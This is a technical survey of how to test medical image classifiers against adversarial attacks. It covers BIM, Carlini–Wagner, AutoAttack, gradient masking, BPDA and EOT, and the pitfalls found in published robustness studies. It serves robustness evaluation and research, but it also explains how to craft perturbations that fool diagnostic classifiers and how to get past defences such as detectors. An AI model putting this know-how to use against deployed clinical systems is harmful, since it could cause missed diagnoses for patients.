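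Both attacks have to use the same norm. Distances from the C&W L2 attack should be compared with results from an L2 version of BIM, which the AdverTorch library includes. After each step, this version scales down the whole change if its Euclidean length exceeds ε, instead of clipping each pixel value separately. AdverTorch's default L2 budget of 0.1 would be very small for a medical image. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, it would change each one by about 0.07 of a grey level.

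A tester can also get distances from BIM, as Carlini and Wagner did, by searching for the smallest ε that works on each image.

### Changes too small to save

Suppose BIM with ε = 0.3/255 raises a pixel value of 100 to 100.3. Saving the result as an 8-bit image rounds it back to 100. Every other pixel also rounds back to its original value, because none changed by more than 0.3. The saved image is identical to the original, so the classifier's output is unchanged.

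Accuracy at ε = 0.3/255, one of the budgets Ma and colleagues used, measures how the network responds to changes in the array of numbers it receives. It doesn't show that anyone could save the altered image as an 8-bit file of the same size and still fool the network.

Rounding can also push a change over the budget. At ε = 0.7/255, BIM can raise a pixel from 100 to 100.7, which rounds to 101, a change of a full grey level. A rise of only 0.4 is rounded back to 100. Setting the budget in whole grey levels prevents rounding from exceeding it. To support a claim about image files, the tester should save each image, reload it, measure the change and run the classifier on the reloaded image.

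Carlini and Wagner's attack rounds its results to valid pixel values. When rounding undid a misclassification in their experiments, changing pixel values one at a time always restored it. They point out that earlier work had mostly ignored the effect of rounding.

Many medical files have more than 256 intensity levels. A 12-bit image has 4,096, so a change of 0.3/255 of the full range is almost five levels and is not rounded away when the image is saved, provided that no software converts the image to 8 bits before it reaches the network.

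For CT, whether a small perturbation is lost when the image is saved also depends on the display window, because software usually shows only part of the scanner's range. CT values are in Hounsfield units, which measure how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays. If the software maps a soft-tissue window, from −160 to 240 units, onto the network's input range of 0 to 1, an ε of 0.3/255 is 0.47 units, which rounding removes if the file stores whole units. With a lung window 1,500 units wide, the same ε is about 1.8 units, so rounding does not remove it.

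Values outside the window cause a worse problem. Bone at 1,000 units lies above the soft-tissue window, so the network receives it as 1. An attack on the windowed image might lower that pixel by only 1/255, but to produce the same input from the scan file, an attacker would have to lower the bone's value from 1,000 units to about 238. If the tester instead attacks the original CT values and computes the gradient through the windowing step, the gradient at such pixels is zero, so BIM doesn't change them.

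### Normalisation, copied channels and resizing

Networks trained on photographs usually expect normalised input, with a fixed mean subtracted from each colour channel and the result divided by a standard deviation. This standard deviation is commonly 0.229 for the red channel, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tester applies ε = 1/255 after normalisation, red values can change by only 0.229 of a grey level. Some medical software divides each scan by its own standard deviation, so the same ε permits larger changes to high-contrast scans than to low-contrast ones.

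The simplest solution is to treat normalisation as the first layer of the classifier and attack the pixel values that go into it. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has a setting for this, and a separate one for the valid pixel range. Torchattacks takes pixel values from 0 to 1. Its C&W code clips anything outside that range, so it would alter a normalised image with negative values before the attack began.

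X-rays, CT and MRI scans are greyscale, but a network designed for photographs needs three channels, so the software copies the image into each. An attack on the three-channel input can change the copies independently and produce coloured noise that a greyscale file cannot store. If BIM raises two copies of a pixel by one grey level and lowers the third by one, their average rises by only a third of a level, and rounding removes this change when the average is saved as 8-bit greyscale.

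When a greyscale scan is copied into three channels to fit a classifier's input, the tester should attack the single greyscale image and let the software copy the result. The gradient for each pixel is then the sum of the gradients for its three copies. If those gradients are 0.03, 0.01 and −0.02, a shared change of ε raises the loss by about 0.02ε, whereas changing each copy independently by up to ε can raise it by about 0.06ε. The independent attack looks stronger only because it uses changes that a greyscale scan can't contain. L2 distances also depend on whether the tester measures them before or after copying, because a change copied into three channels is √3, or about 1.7, times as long as the same change in one.

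Most of these studies attack images that the software has already shrunk to the network's input size. An attacker who can only alter the original file must make changes that survive the shrinking. If the resizing step is differentiable, the tester can compute gradients through it and attack the full-size image directly.

Resizing sometimes helps the attacker by allowing changes smaller than one grey level in the network's input. Suppose the software shrinks an X-ray from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 by averaging blocks of 16 pixels, and keeps fractions after averaging. Raising 5 of the 16 pixels in a block by one grey level raises the average by 0.31, so an 8-bit file can change the network's input by about 0.3/255. The pixels in the file still change by a whole grey level, so the budget reported for an attack on files should be one grey level.

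### Which errors to count

Accuracy can hide the most dangerous errors when a disease is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, and a classifier detects 40 of them. It also clears 931 of the 950 healthy X-rays. One attack hides all 40 detected cases, while another causes a false alarm on every healthy X-ray:

| Situation | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Diseased detected | Healthy cleared |
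|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.1% | 89% | 80% | 98% |
| Attack hides disease | 93.1% | 49% | 0% | 98% |
| Attack causes false alarms | 4.0% | 40% | 80% | 0% |

The first attack makes the classifier miss every collapsed lung, but accuracy falls by only four points. Balanced accuracy shows that both attacks do serious damage, and the rates in the last two columns show what kind of damage. A paper should report both rates separately, especially for a classifier like Ma and colleagues' chest network, which had high clean accuracy but an AUC of only 61.25%.

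AUC can also fail to show the damage. The original C&W attack with κ = 0 stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, so in this example it might lower each detected case to a disease probability of 49.9%. If the classifier calls anything above 50% diseased, it misses all 40. But nearly 98% of the healthy X-rays still have lower probabilities, so the AUC for these cases would still be high. If the attack also raised every healthy X-ray to 50.1%, the AUC would drop to zero. A paper that reports AUC should therefore state which classes the tester attacked and whether the attack stopped at the first error.

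Papers also differ in how they treat images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. Carlini and Wagner left such images out of their ImageNet test because, if a classifier is 80% accurate, an attack that accepts any wrong class doesn't need to change the other 20% of images. Ghamizi and colleagues define the success rate as one minus the accuracy on attacked images, which counts existing mistakes as successes.

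If a classifier has 80% clean accuracy and an attack fools it on three quarters of the images it got right, its robust accuracy is 20%. The attack's success rate is 75% if the tester counts only images that were classified correctly before the attack, and 80% if existing mistakes also count as successes. A paper can report any of these figures as long as it also gives the clean accuracy and the rule for counting.

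If the tester supplies no labels, untargeted attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox push each image away from the classifier's own answer instead of the true diagnosis. This default may explain why the attack in the oncology experiment seemed to correct the models' mistakes. Nicolae and colleagues advise against supplying true labels because of label leaking. A tester can instead count every image the classifier got wrong before the attack as an error, whatever the attack does to it. For the remaining images, the classifier's answer matches the true label, so it makes no difference which one the attack uses.

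### X-rays with several findings

A classifier such as CheXNet decides on each finding separately, using a logit and threshold for each, and the thresholds often differ. The usual C&W margin compares the correct class's logit with the highest other logit, which is not meaningful when an image can show both findings.

The margin has to be defined for each finding instead. If the finding is present, the margin is its logit minus its threshold. If it is absent, the margin is the threshold minus the logit. In both cases, a positive margin means that the classifier is right. Here is an invented X-ray that shows only an effusion, which is fluid around the lung:

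| Finding | Truth | Logit | Threshold | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | present | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Mass | absent | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Hernia | absent | −3.0 | −2.2 | 0.8 |

If an attack used the ordinary C&W margin and moved the logits for effusion and mass to 0.1 each, the margin would be zero, so the attack would stop and count as a success. But effusion would still be above its threshold and mass would still be below its own, so none of the three decisions would have changed.

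The result also depends on the attack's goal. An attack that counts any error as success would probably raise a false alarm for hernia, which has the smallest margin. An attack meant to hide the effusion has to lower the effusion margin from 1.2 to below zero, and the tester must decide whether the other findings have to stay correct. BIM's usual loss sums the cross-entropy over all findings. Most findings are absent from most X-rays, so BIM may use much of its perturbation budget to create false alarms, while the classifier still detects the real disease.

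Ghamizi and colleagues studied these problems with seven models, three large collections of chest X-rays and 18 findings. They also reviewed 16 earlier publications, all of which tested on a single collection. Nine reduced the task to two classes, and nine tested only one network design. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks such as PGD or C&W, but with few steps and small budgets.

Their own tests used PGD. To allow for several findings at once, they compared the classifier's top k findings with the true top k and counted the overlap. If two of the top three match, the score is 67%. Six of the models were DenseNet-121 networks trained on different data. These are their scores on the NIH collection, attacked with 25 steps at ε = 1/255:

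| Training data | Top 1, attacked directly | Top 1, images made on other models | Top 3, attacked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.78% | 15.66–15.81% | 21.41% |
| CheXpert | 1.62% | 1.31–1.38% | 6.28% |
| PadChest | 8.25% | 9.00–9.97% | 34.94% |
| MIMIC | 8.16% | 8.00–8.47% | 27.94% |
| RSNA | 8.09% | 7.09–7.28% | 21.16% |
| NIH, CheXpert and PadChest | 4.78% | 2.25–2.53% | 32.12% |

The NIH model ranks first when only the top finding is counted (k = 1), but the PadChest model ranks first when the top three are counted (k = 3). Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that robustness varies widely with the training data, and that earlier reports of 100% attack success on chest X-rays are far from true.

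The table doesn't support such strong conclusions, because the paper gives no scores for clean images. Some models may have ranked the findings badly before the attack. Scores hardly depended on which network the attacked images came from, and three models did worse on images made to attack other networks than on images made to attack them, although direct attacks should normally be stronger. A low starting score or an attack that had not converged could explain much of this pattern.

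If an X-ray shows one disease, the top-three score depends on an arbitrary choice, because the other 17 findings are all absent and tie for the two remaining "true" places. Ghamizi and colleagues define the score by comparison with the true labels but later describe it as measuring change from the model's original prediction. The second definition would avoid the ties and give every clean image a perfect score, but it would measure whether the prediction is stable rather than whether the diagnosis is correct.

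Their attack that steers the model towards implausible diagnoses is more useful. They counted how often findings occur together in the NIH collection, then aimed PGD at findings that rarely accompany the model's top one. This lowered the NIH model's top-finding score to 2.69%, compared with 13.78% under ordinary PGD. They also propose a risk score that rises when the attack pushes the model towards these unlikely combinations, but it measures harm only roughly, because confusing two diseases that rarely occur together isn't always dangerous.

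Which model was best again depended on the measure. In one version of the targeted attack, the RSNA model had the lowest mean squared error but scored 0% on both the top finding and the top three. Someone choosing a model by one of these measures could pick the worst model by another.

### What the software runs

The main libraries agree on what BIM is, but their defaults differ. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and *Gradient-based attacks*, the documentation for an older version of the Python library Foolbox, both define BIM as PGD without a random start. Torchattacks likewise starts BIM at the original image and PGD at a random point.

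Older versions of Foolbox also search for the best ε by default. They begin with ε = 0.3 and ten steps of 0.05, then adjust ε and the step size together. In this mode, the tester's ε is only a starting value, so a tester who sets ε = 1/255 without turning the search off could get successful attacks with much larger changes. The resulting accuracy would be as hard to interpret as accuracy under the original C&W attack. The L2 PGD attack in the current version of Foolbox sets the step size as a fraction of ε, so the two change together.

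C&W defaults vary much more. The table gives the most gradients that each L2 implementation computes for one image, including ARES, another robustness library. The last row shows the settings Carlini and Wagner used to compare loss functions:

| Implementation | Values of c | Steps for each | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torchattacks | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| ARES | 4 | 200 | 800 |
| Perceptron | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
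| Carlini and Wagner | 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 |

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also searches over c, but version 1.0 replaces the Adam optimiser with gradient descent that doubles or halves its step size.

The C&W code in Torchattacks fixes c at 1 and returns the original image when it finds no misclassified version. Averaging the distances of all returned images therefore counts each failure as a distance of zero, which makes the classifier look easier to fool than it is.

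It also leaves out the slight stretch of the pixel scale that Carlini and Wagner used, so it can never change a pixel that is exactly black or white. This means it can't alter a pure black background in an MRI scan or retinal photograph, although BIM can.

The code also miscalculates the margin when logits are negative. To exclude a class, it sets that class's logit to zero before taking the maximum, so it treats negative logits as zero. If the correct class has a logit of −1 and the only other class has −3, the code computes a margin of 0 instead of 2. With κ = 0, that margin already meets the attack's target, although the classifier is still right. The code can also stop a whole batch early when its total loss rises, so the result for one scan can depend on the others in the batch.

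### What to report

For someone else to repeat an attack, a paper should give:

- The model, its weights and every preprocessing step in order, including the point at which the attack changes the image.
- The norm, the budgets and their pixel scale, and whether the tester saved and reloaded the images before classifying them.
- For BIM, the loss, step size, number of steps, starting point and number of restarts.
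- For C&W, the variant, κ, the values of c, the optimiser and its learning rate, the number of steps, and the distance or failure for each image.
- The software version and any defaults the tester changed.
- The error the attack aimed for, with the margin and threshold for each finding if there are several.
- The number of images in each class and the rule for images that were already misclassified.
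- Clean and attacked results for each class at every budget, and what happened when the tester doubled the number of steps.

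## When do BIM and Carlini–Wagner still overstate robustness?

BIM and the C&W attack overstate a classifier's robustness when they miss adversarial examples within the allowed perturbation size. This can happen because the tester chose poor settings or because the model's gradients don't guide the search to those examples. AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, avoids many of these failures, but testing some defences still requires an attack designed for them.

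### Searches that stall

With the wrong step size, BIM can miss an error however long it runs. The two-pixel classifier from earlier has the margin 0.4 − a − 0.2b + 1.5ab, and BIM fooled it in two steps of 0.25. With steps of 1, the whole budget, BIM jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Both slopes are positive there, so it lowers both pixels by 1 and returns to (0, 0). It keeps repeating these two moves, so the margin alternates between 0.4 and 0.7 and the classifier looks robust.

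Doubling the number of steps, the usual convergence check, wouldn't reveal this problem. Croce and Hein found a milder version of it on real networks. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes, and the loss tended to level off below the value that an adaptive step size reached. A flat accuracy curve therefore shows that more steps no longer help this attack, but the classifier may still make errors that the attack can't find.

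BIM's single starting point can cause a similar failure. Suppose that raising one pixel steadily lowers the margin from 0.4 to 0.1 at the limit, while lowering the pixel raises the margin to 0.5 before reducing it to −0.2. BIM follows the slope at the clean image, so it raises the pixel and misses the error that lowering it would cause. PGD finds the error if a random start lands past the 0.5 peak. If each start has a 25% chance of landing there, five starts will all miss the error 24% of the time.

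If a C&W search stops too early, it overestimates the distance to the nearest error. For example, if a scan's nearest error is 2 grey levels away but C&W stops after finding one at 5, the scan wrongly counts as robust at a budget of 3. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many each attack needed to converge. The Torchattacks default of 50 steps is below that range.

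### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients if it has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help an attack find them. Very large logits can cause this by making the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, as happened with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model with this problem that classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 79.67% under an attack using cross-entropy, but only 41.16% under one using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

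Processing images before they reach the network can also mask gradients. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. BIM then leaves the image unchanged, and C&W is guided only by its distance term, which keeps it at the original image. Changing the loss doesn't help, because the rounding blocks the gradient of any loss computed from the network's output.

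*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gets around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack applies the real rounding step when computing the model's output, but treats the derivative of rounding as 1 when computing the gradient. This is reasonable because the rounded image looks much like the original. The gradient is approximate, so the attack often needs more steps. Leaving the rounding out of both calculations works much worse, or not at all.

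Random processing, such as resizing each image by a random amount, changes the gradient every time the attack computes it, so a single gradient may point the wrong way. Suppose a pixel's gradient is 0.12 half the time and −0.08 the other half, which averages 0.02. One sample has the right sign 50% of the time, while the average of 20 samples has it about 75% of the time. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) attacks the average over many random versions of the image.

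The original C&W attack with κ = 0 has an extra weakness here because it stops right at the boundary between two classes, where a slightly different resize can undo the misclassification. Croce and Hein left a similar minimum-distance attack out of their tests on randomised models for this reason.

### Warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five results that suggest gradient masking:

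- A one-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Trying 100,000 or more random changes finds errors that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

Any of these warning signs can also come from a badly set-up attack on an ordinary model. For example, FGSM beat BIM on one of Fime and colleagues' CT classifiers, probably because BIM's steps were too short to use the whole perturbation budget. The tester should correct the step size and number of steps, then check whether the warning sign remains.

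Passing all five checks doesn't rule out gradient masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object that researchers had begun treating the checks as a sufficient test. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network, and argue that the checks don't cover every known case of gradient masking. The original paper had also warned of this.

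### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that a tester wouldn't have to tune anything for each model. It has four parts:

| Part | How it searches | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Shortens its steps when progress stalls | BIM's fixed step size |
| Targeted Auto-PGD with a logit-ratio loss | Aims at nine likely wrong classes in turn | Vanishing cross-entropy gradients and reliance on a single run |
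| FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary attack) | Repeatedly treats the class boundary as flat and moves towards it | C&W's long search for the constant c |
| Square Attack | Tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help | Dependence on gradients |

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the budget. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after 22 steps, then after 41, 57 and so on at shorter intervals. At each check, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size.

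On the two-pixel classifier, Auto-PGD without its momentum term would bounce back and forth with steps of 2 and then 1, without finding an error. After the second halving, it would restart from (0, 0) with a step of 0.5, move to (0.5, 0.5) and then reach (1, 0), where the margin is −0.6.

Adapting the step size made a fairly small difference on average. On the 43 models that Croce and Hein used to compare losses, average accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was 54.00%, less than a percentage point lower than under fixed-step PGD. Changing the loss lowered accuracy more, to 49.46% with the C&W margin and 48.53% with the logit-ratio loss.

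The logit-ratio loss, which Croce and Hein call the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), divides the margin by another difference between logits:

DLR = −(correct logit − highest other logit) ÷ (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the DLR is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 raises the C&W margin from 2 to 2,000 but leaves the DLR at −0.5. The targeted version replaces the third-highest logit with the average of the third- and fourth-highest.

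AutoAttack's difference-of-logits-ratio loss is a problem for many medical classifiers, because its targeted version needs at least four classes and its untargeted version needs at least three. With two classes, the loss could only divide the margin by its own size, so the result is always 1 or −1 and has no useful gradient. A tester with a two-class model can run Auto-PGD with the C&W margin instead, because rescaling the logits doesn't change the signs of its gradient. The paper should report this change, because the test is no longer standard AutoAttack.

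### Scoring each image by its worst result

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. The resulting robust accuracy can be much lower than the accuracy under the best single attack. Suppose a tester runs BIM and C&W on 20 scans with the same budget and norm. BIM fails only on scans 3 and 8, and C&W fails only on scans 11 and 17. Each attack leaves 10% accuracy, so the lower of the two scores is also 10%. But at least one attack succeeds on every scan, so the joint robust accuracy is 0%.

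The effect on real models is usually smaller. On one CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests, the most successful single attack left 29.10% accuracy, and all four together left 26.93%. Combining attacks matters more when one of them fails completely. On another model, Auto-PGD left 89.48% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% with the logit-ratio loss.

### How far published claims fell

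In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. Robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.93% for one CIFAR-10 model and from 64.25% to zero for a handwritten-digit model.

The exception's inventors had tested it with PGD, using 200 steps and 180 restarts. They reported 52.81% robust accuracy and AutoAttack gave 52.84%, so PGD was just as good a test of this model, though it took much more computation. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network also held up fairly well, with its robust accuracy dropping from 47.04% to 44.04%. Several defences that had been reported as more robust than this network turned out to be considerably less robust.

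Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised models with a version of AutoAttack that, for most of the models, averages gradients over 20 samples. All nine scored lower than their papers had reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

### Why some defences need their own attack

An adaptive attack is designed around a particular defence. BPDA and EOT are general techniques for building one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the budgets set in the defences' own papers.

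AutoAttack applies the same procedure to every model, so it can miss weaknesses that a different attack would expose. Croce and Hein found this with k-winners-take-all, a CIFAR-10 defence that makes gradients unreliable by making the classifier's output jump as the image changes. The paper proposing the defence reported 52.4% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with twice as many queries and ten restarts, robust accuracy was only 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. They describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence.

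To allow for overstated robustness, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the lowest accuracy known under any attack (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

A clinic that puts a detector in front of its classifier would also need an adaptive test. AutoAttack is designed only to change the diagnosis, so the detector might flag all its images and make the system look safe. That result wouldn't be enough, because an attacker needs only one method that works and the defender has to rule out all of them. An adapted attack would add the detector's score to the loss and search for images that fool both the classifier and the detector.

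Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) evaluated a randomised model more fully in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Their network uses coupled oscillators instead of ordinary artificial neurons, and it had 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training. They tested it with the randomised version of AutoAttack, averaging 20 gradients, and with PGD at 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. They also ran Square Attack separately and tested the network on adversarial images computed on a ResNet-50.

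These checks cover much of the list of warning signs, but accuracy this high without adversarial training still calls for caution because many earlier claims of this kind were later disproved. An attack designed around the oscillators, or one that averages more gradients at each step, would be a stricter test.

### Medical studies in 2025 and 2026

Mouton and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their adversarially trained MedMNIST classifiers, but other recent medical papers have run only parts of it or left it out.

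Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, give FGSM, PGD and partial AutoAttack scores for the same models. They trained five network designs to separate benign from malignant skin lesions, first normally and then on PGD images at 2/255. They attacked 660 test images at 4/255. These are the accuracies after adversarial training, with the last column showing what the paper calls "Auto-CE":

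| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Auto-CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.27% | 81.21% | 78.64% | 73.79% |
| DenseNet121 | 70.15% | 85.61% | 64.70% | 46.97% |
| ResNet-50 | 60.15% | 82.73% | 66.21% | 27.88% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 46.52% | 80.76% | 46.06% | 7.42% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.15% | 66.36% | 19.85% | 0.15% |

PGD overstated robustness for all five models, by about 5 points for ConvNeXt and nearly 39 for EfficientNet-B2. It also put ResNet-50 slightly ahead of DenseNet121, but ResNet-50 was 19 points behind under the stronger test. PGD used a fixed step of half the perturbation budget, which may have been too coarse.

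Neethunath and colleagues describe their test as the "gold standard" AutoAttack suite, but they list settings for only two of its four attacks, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and Square Attack. The third, Auto-PGD with the logit-ratio loss, doesn't work with two classes, but they could have used the C&W margin as the loss instead. They could also have run the fourth, FAB. The missing attacks might have lowered the scores further.

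The results for individual networks have more serious problems. Three of the five networks were more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, and ResNet-50 was also more accurate under PGD. Label leaking or a mistake in how the software processed the clean images could cause this. On clean images, the AUC was 45.2% for ResNet-50 and 39.3% for EfficientNet-B2, both worse than guessing. Neethunath and colleagues also trained each network only once, so their ranking of designs is weak evidence about which to choose.

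ConvNeXt has the most believable result, with a clean AUC of 92.0%, but it needs another check. Even without adversarial training, it kept 12.73% accuracy under the partial AutoAttack, whereas the other four models kept 0.30% or less. Undefended skin classifiers usually fail at much smaller budgets than 4/255, so ConvNeXt may be partly masking its gradients. Running Auto-PGD with the margin loss and Square Attack with more queries would help test this.

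Another reason to doubt ConvNeXt's result is that it did well at twice the budget it trained on. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network with PGD at ε = 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Its accuracy was 72.98% at that budget but only 8.35% at 0.2. This shows that robustness can fall sharply when the budget doubles, although the datasets and networks are too different for it to show that ConvNeXt's result is wrong.

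Durgule mainly asked whether the course of a PGD attack reveals how robust a model is. He compared the network above with one trained at ε = 0.2, which kept 68.24% accuracy at the larger budget. The average loss rose similarly for both during a 20-step attack. He concludes that models with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness, and that the number of steps before the first error distinguishes them better.

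The comparison doesn't support this well, because the loss curves are for ε = 0.1 but the large difference in robustness is at ε = 0.2. At 0.1, the two networks had similar accuracies, 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar loss curves. Of the clean images each network classified correctly, about 85% withstood the attack at 0.1 for the first network and about 89% for the second, so the number of steps before an error shouldn't differ much either. The study used no medical images and didn't run AutoAttack.

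C&W is still a common baseline in medical work. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* compares a new attack with FGSM, PGD and C&W, but not with AutoAttack. The new attack adjusts the text input to an image generator, which redraws the X-ray without having to stay within a pixel budget. On classifiers for partial lung collapse, it lowered the AUC to between 38.9% and 56.5%, further than the three older attacks did. Clinicians' readings stayed the same for 95.9% of these images.

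If PGD left a higher AUC than that, it was probably a weak baseline, because BIM had cut the AUC of Ma and colleagues' chest classifier to 0.00% with a perturbation of only 1/255. The new attack does expose errors that both AutoAttack and a test with a small pixel budget would miss, but it is much less clear that the attack is stronger than a properly run PGD.

### What BIM and C&W are still good for

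BIM takes little compute as a first check, since a 40-step run needs 40 gradients per image. For an image that resists every attack, AutoAttack needs 1,000 gradients for Auto-PGD, 900 FAB steps and 5,000 Square Attack queries. If BIM reduces accuracy to 0%, the other attacks are unnecessary because they cannot lower it further. When accuracy stays higher, at 60% for example, the tester should go on to AutoAttack and, for an unusual defence, an adapted attack.

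The original C&W attack is still useful for measuring how small a change can cause an error, which can distinguish between classifiers that all score 0% under AutoAttack. Comparing its distances with FAB's is a good way to detect a search that stopped too early. The tester should keep the shorter distance for each image, provided both attacks used the same norm.
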